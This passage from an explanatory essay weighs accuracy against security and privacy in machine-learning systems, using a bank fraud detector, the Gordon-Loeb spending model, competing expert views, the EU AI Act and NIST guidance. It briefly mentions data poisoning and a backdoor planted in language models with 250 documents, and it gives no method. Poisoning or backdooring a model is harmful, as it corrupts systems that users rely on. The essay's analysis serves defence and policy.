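Fixed minimums protect things that nobody should trade away, but they may leave no options or too many. If the bank also required an attack success rate below 10%, nothing in the table would qualify. If it required only a rate below 65%, three options would still qualify, and the minimums wouldn't help it choose among them. The cutoffs are also arbitrary, since a delay of 101 milliseconds fails and one of 99 passes, although no customer could tell the difference.

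A company can also meet a minimum by choosing a measure that favors its model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when somebody alters the inputs. By that measure, a model that falls from 60% to 58% is more robust than one that falls from 95% to 85%, even though the second model is more accurate with or without an attack.

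A strict ranking puts one goal first and uses the others only to break ties. If security comes first, the bank must choose the slow detector with 15% attack success over the hardened one with 20%, however much worse the slow one does on the other goals. A detector that blocked every payment would rank higher still. The ranking becomes sensible only if the bank decides how much security is enough, which amounts to setting a minimum instead of ranking strictly.

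A weighted sum converts everything into one unit, usually money. This is reasonable for comparing fraud losses with staff costs, since the bank pays both, but harder to defend when the losses fall on different people. If the bank values a leaked customer record at $100, it should accept leaking 10,000 records to prevent slightly more than $1 million of fraud, although the customers whose records leak may get none of the savings. The bank avoids this trade-off by setting a minimum level of privacy.

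Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three detectors have accuracies of 95%, 93% and 92%, and attack success rates of 60%, 45% and 20%. None is worse than another on both counts, yet no choice of weights gives the 93% detector the best score, because any weights that put it above the 92% detector also put the 95% detector above both. But a bank that needs at least 93% accuracy and badly needs to reduce fraud should choose the 93% detector, which it would find by setting the minimum accuracy first and then comparing attack success rates.

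### How much to spend

The bank treated hardening as all or nothing, but engineers can often harden a system partly. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a widely used model of how much to spend in such cases. Let L be the average loss if every attack succeeded, v the probability that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and S(z) the probability after spending z. The net benefit of spending z is

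(v − S(z)) × L − z.

The best amount to spend is the one at which one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For two broad families of curves S, Gordon and Loeb proved that this amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of v × L, the expected loss without extra spending.

In the first version of the fraud example, before the privacy requirement, full hardening breaks even with doing nothing at 100 attempts a year, but partial hardening is better than either at that point. Suppose the attack success rate is S(z) = 0.6/(1 + z), where z is spending on hardening in millions of dollars. The rate is then 60% with no spending and 20% with the full $2 million. At 100 attempts a year, both options cost the bank $3 million in total. Spending about $730,000 would cut the success rate to 35% and the total to about $2.46 million. Spending the full $2 million is best only at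 300 attempts.

The 37% rule assumes that each extra dollar buys less security than the last, and that the company cares only about its average loss, which must not be catastrophic. The model also covers a single decision and uses a fixed probability of attack, so it leaves out attackers who respond to the defence.

Some defences clearly violate the first assumption. A network that is only half isolated keeps nobody out, so the first half of the money spent on isolating it adds almost no protection. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed curves for which the best level of spending is close to 100% of the expected loss.

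The assumption about average losses matters most for rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion is an average loss of $1 million, so the rule would cap spending at about $370,000. That may be far too little for a company that the loss would bankrupt. The rule also covers only the company's own losses unless somebody adds the harm to others. If model weights are stolen, that harm could be much larger than the developer's own loss. So the rule is a useful check on spending against ordinary fraud, but a poor guide to how much to spend protecting a dangerous AI model.

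### Three views on what should come first

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want security to come before performance. They believe, based on the theorems about private and poisoning-resistant averaging, that large models trained on data from millions of strangers can't be both highly accurate and secure. They therefore call for a moratorium on deploying and selling such models on a large scale.

They also want regulators to adopt a "presumption of non-compliance". Large models would count as breaking the law, for example on privacy or discrimination, until their developers proved otherwise to an independent, well-funded agency. They compare this to the rules for aircraft and medicines. Developers would have to pay for the evidence, so civil society would no longer have to look for violations without money or access.

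They argue that testing after release can't replace this because nobody can try every prompt users will think of. They note that 15% of each day's Google searches are entirely new. They also distrust companies' own safety claims, and disclose that Google's approval system long delayed their paper because one of them was also affiliated with Google.

Raff and colleagues start from the costs to an ordinary company. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate. They calculate when the loss of accuracy is worth it, on the generous assumptions that every attack fools an ordinary model and that a robust model handles attacks as well as it handles normal inputs. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up and p the share of predictions that are attacks, and all errors cost the same, the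 robust model is better only if

p × A > z.

For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Losing two points of accuracy is worthwhile only if more than 2% of predictions are attacks. But Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an error caused by an attacker can cost far more than an ordinary one, because it is harder to collect from a thief than from an honest borrower. If it costs 100 times as much, a two-point loss is worthwhile once about 0.02% of predictions are attacks.

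Raff and colleagues think most companies should first change the system around the model. A company can digitally sign each training example and its label, so that later tampering is obvious. It can require a credit card to open an account, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. Sometimes it shouldn't use the model at all. Criminals took $77 million from a Chinese government tax system by getting past face recognition with stolen photos and deepfakes. Raff and colleagues say that registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better defence than a more robust face recognition model.

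Evtimov and colleagues give another reason to consider defenses outside the model. When they attacked real products, they seldom succeeded on the first try, even with full knowledge of the software. They suggest cutting off anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. Suppose the criminals' 60% success rate in the bank example comes from trying up to ten disguises per attempt. If the tries are independent, each works about 9% of the time, and a limit of three tries would cut the success rate to 24%. The limit is nearly as effective as hardening and doesn't reduce the detector's accuracy, but it fails if criminals can easily open new accounts.

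The cryptographic tradition, which Goldwasser, Villa and their colleagues apply to machine learning, prioritizes proved guarantees. The defender doesn't have to predict which attack criminals will choose, and other people can check the proof and examine its assumptions for flaws. However, somebody still has to decide whether real attackers fit the threat model and whether the protection is worth the trade-offs.

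### Where the three views disagree on facts

Researchers disagree about how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks that used machine learning maliciously and found few. They rate most poisoning attacks as unrealistic for an average company. But the figures behind their ratings are their own judgments, and a company may never notice a successful attack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point instead to the billions of fake accounts on social media as evidence that many people already try to influence what models learn.

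They also have different systems in mind. A company that labels its own data can check who worked on it, so signatures are useful, but they don't help if the text was already poisoned when the company collected it from the web. The experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor makes it hard to call poisoning unrealistic for language models, even if Raff and colleagues are right about a factory's defect detector.

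A successful attack can also harm people outside the company that runs the system. Raff and colleagues mostly compare costs to the company, while El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry about disinformation, public health and national security. A company that considers only its own costs will spend too little on preventing those wider harms, even if it estimates the number of attacks correctly.

The proposed moratorium is too broad because it would cover any model with many parameters that learns mostly from varied, user-generated data. Read literally, that could include a spam filter trained on users' messages, and switching it off would make those users less safe. The case for requiring evidence before release is stronger for a model that could help thousands of people cause serious harm.

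The cryptographic approach works only for harms that somebody can define precisely, so developers and regulators still have to rely on tests and judgment to deal with harmful advice.

Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for banks, governments, their suppliers and companies whose models become part of other companies' products, because these face persistent or well-funded attackers. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix easier weaknesses. The bank in the example is one of these exceptions, so it should probably keep developing the hardened detector while it uses phone checks.

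### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no numbers for these tradeoffs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" degree throughout its life. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that judge people's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's detector would probably not be covered by Article 15, but a model that decides who gets a loan would be.

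In the Act, robustness mostly means coping with accidents such as faults and unexpected inputs, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think this makes the duty slightly stricter for accidents, because a company has more control over its own mistakes than over what criminals do.

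Where appropriate, companies must take measures against threats such as poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't require complete resistance to attack, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so a level of resistance that is acceptable when a product goes on sale may later be too low.

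Under the Act, companies should also consider the requirements together. The risk management rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page call for an "appropriate balance" between measures and allow some risk to remain if it is "acceptable". A company can therefore combine an imperfect model with other safeguards, as in Raff and colleagues' approach. Article 15 mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness. But Nolte and colleagues argue that the company must assess each component separately, including the model, before it judges the whole system.

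The Act requires companies to state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it in the system's instructions. Article 13 also requires them to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that they tested and that users can expect. These statements could resemble security guarantees if companies specify the attackers and the test conditions.

Article 15 doesn't yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

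The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard can presume they meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard for the Act, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so companies have no official standard yet for the appropriate level of robustness or cybersecurity.

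### NIST's guidance and who decides

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) says that organizations usually have to balance qualities such as accuracy, security and privacy, and that treating each one separately won't make a system trustworthy. It notes, for example, that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning (Vassilev et al.) likewise says that organizations will usually have to accept tradeoffs and decide which qualities to put first.

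The framework leaves the organization, its industry and any applicable laws to determine how much risk is acceptable. It does set something close to a minimum: if a system poses unacceptable risks, such as imminent severe harm, development and deployment should stop until those risks can be managed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would keep a system off the market by default, while NIST lets the organization decide whether the system's risks are unacceptable.

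Under both the AI Act and NIST's framework, the company that builds the system makes most decisions at first. For most uses in Annex III, European law lets the company assess its own compliance, though public authorities can later investigate and order changes. The company usually knows the system best, but it profits from setting the security level too low when other people bear the harm, including customers, who usually have no say in the level.

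A company's engineers can estimate how much a defence reduces accuracy, but they shouldn't decide alone how many leaked records are acceptable. That decision should involve someone who represents the people in the records, and the company should write down who made it and why. Until the missing standards are published, that document will be much of the evidence the company can show an authority that asks why its level of security was appropriate.
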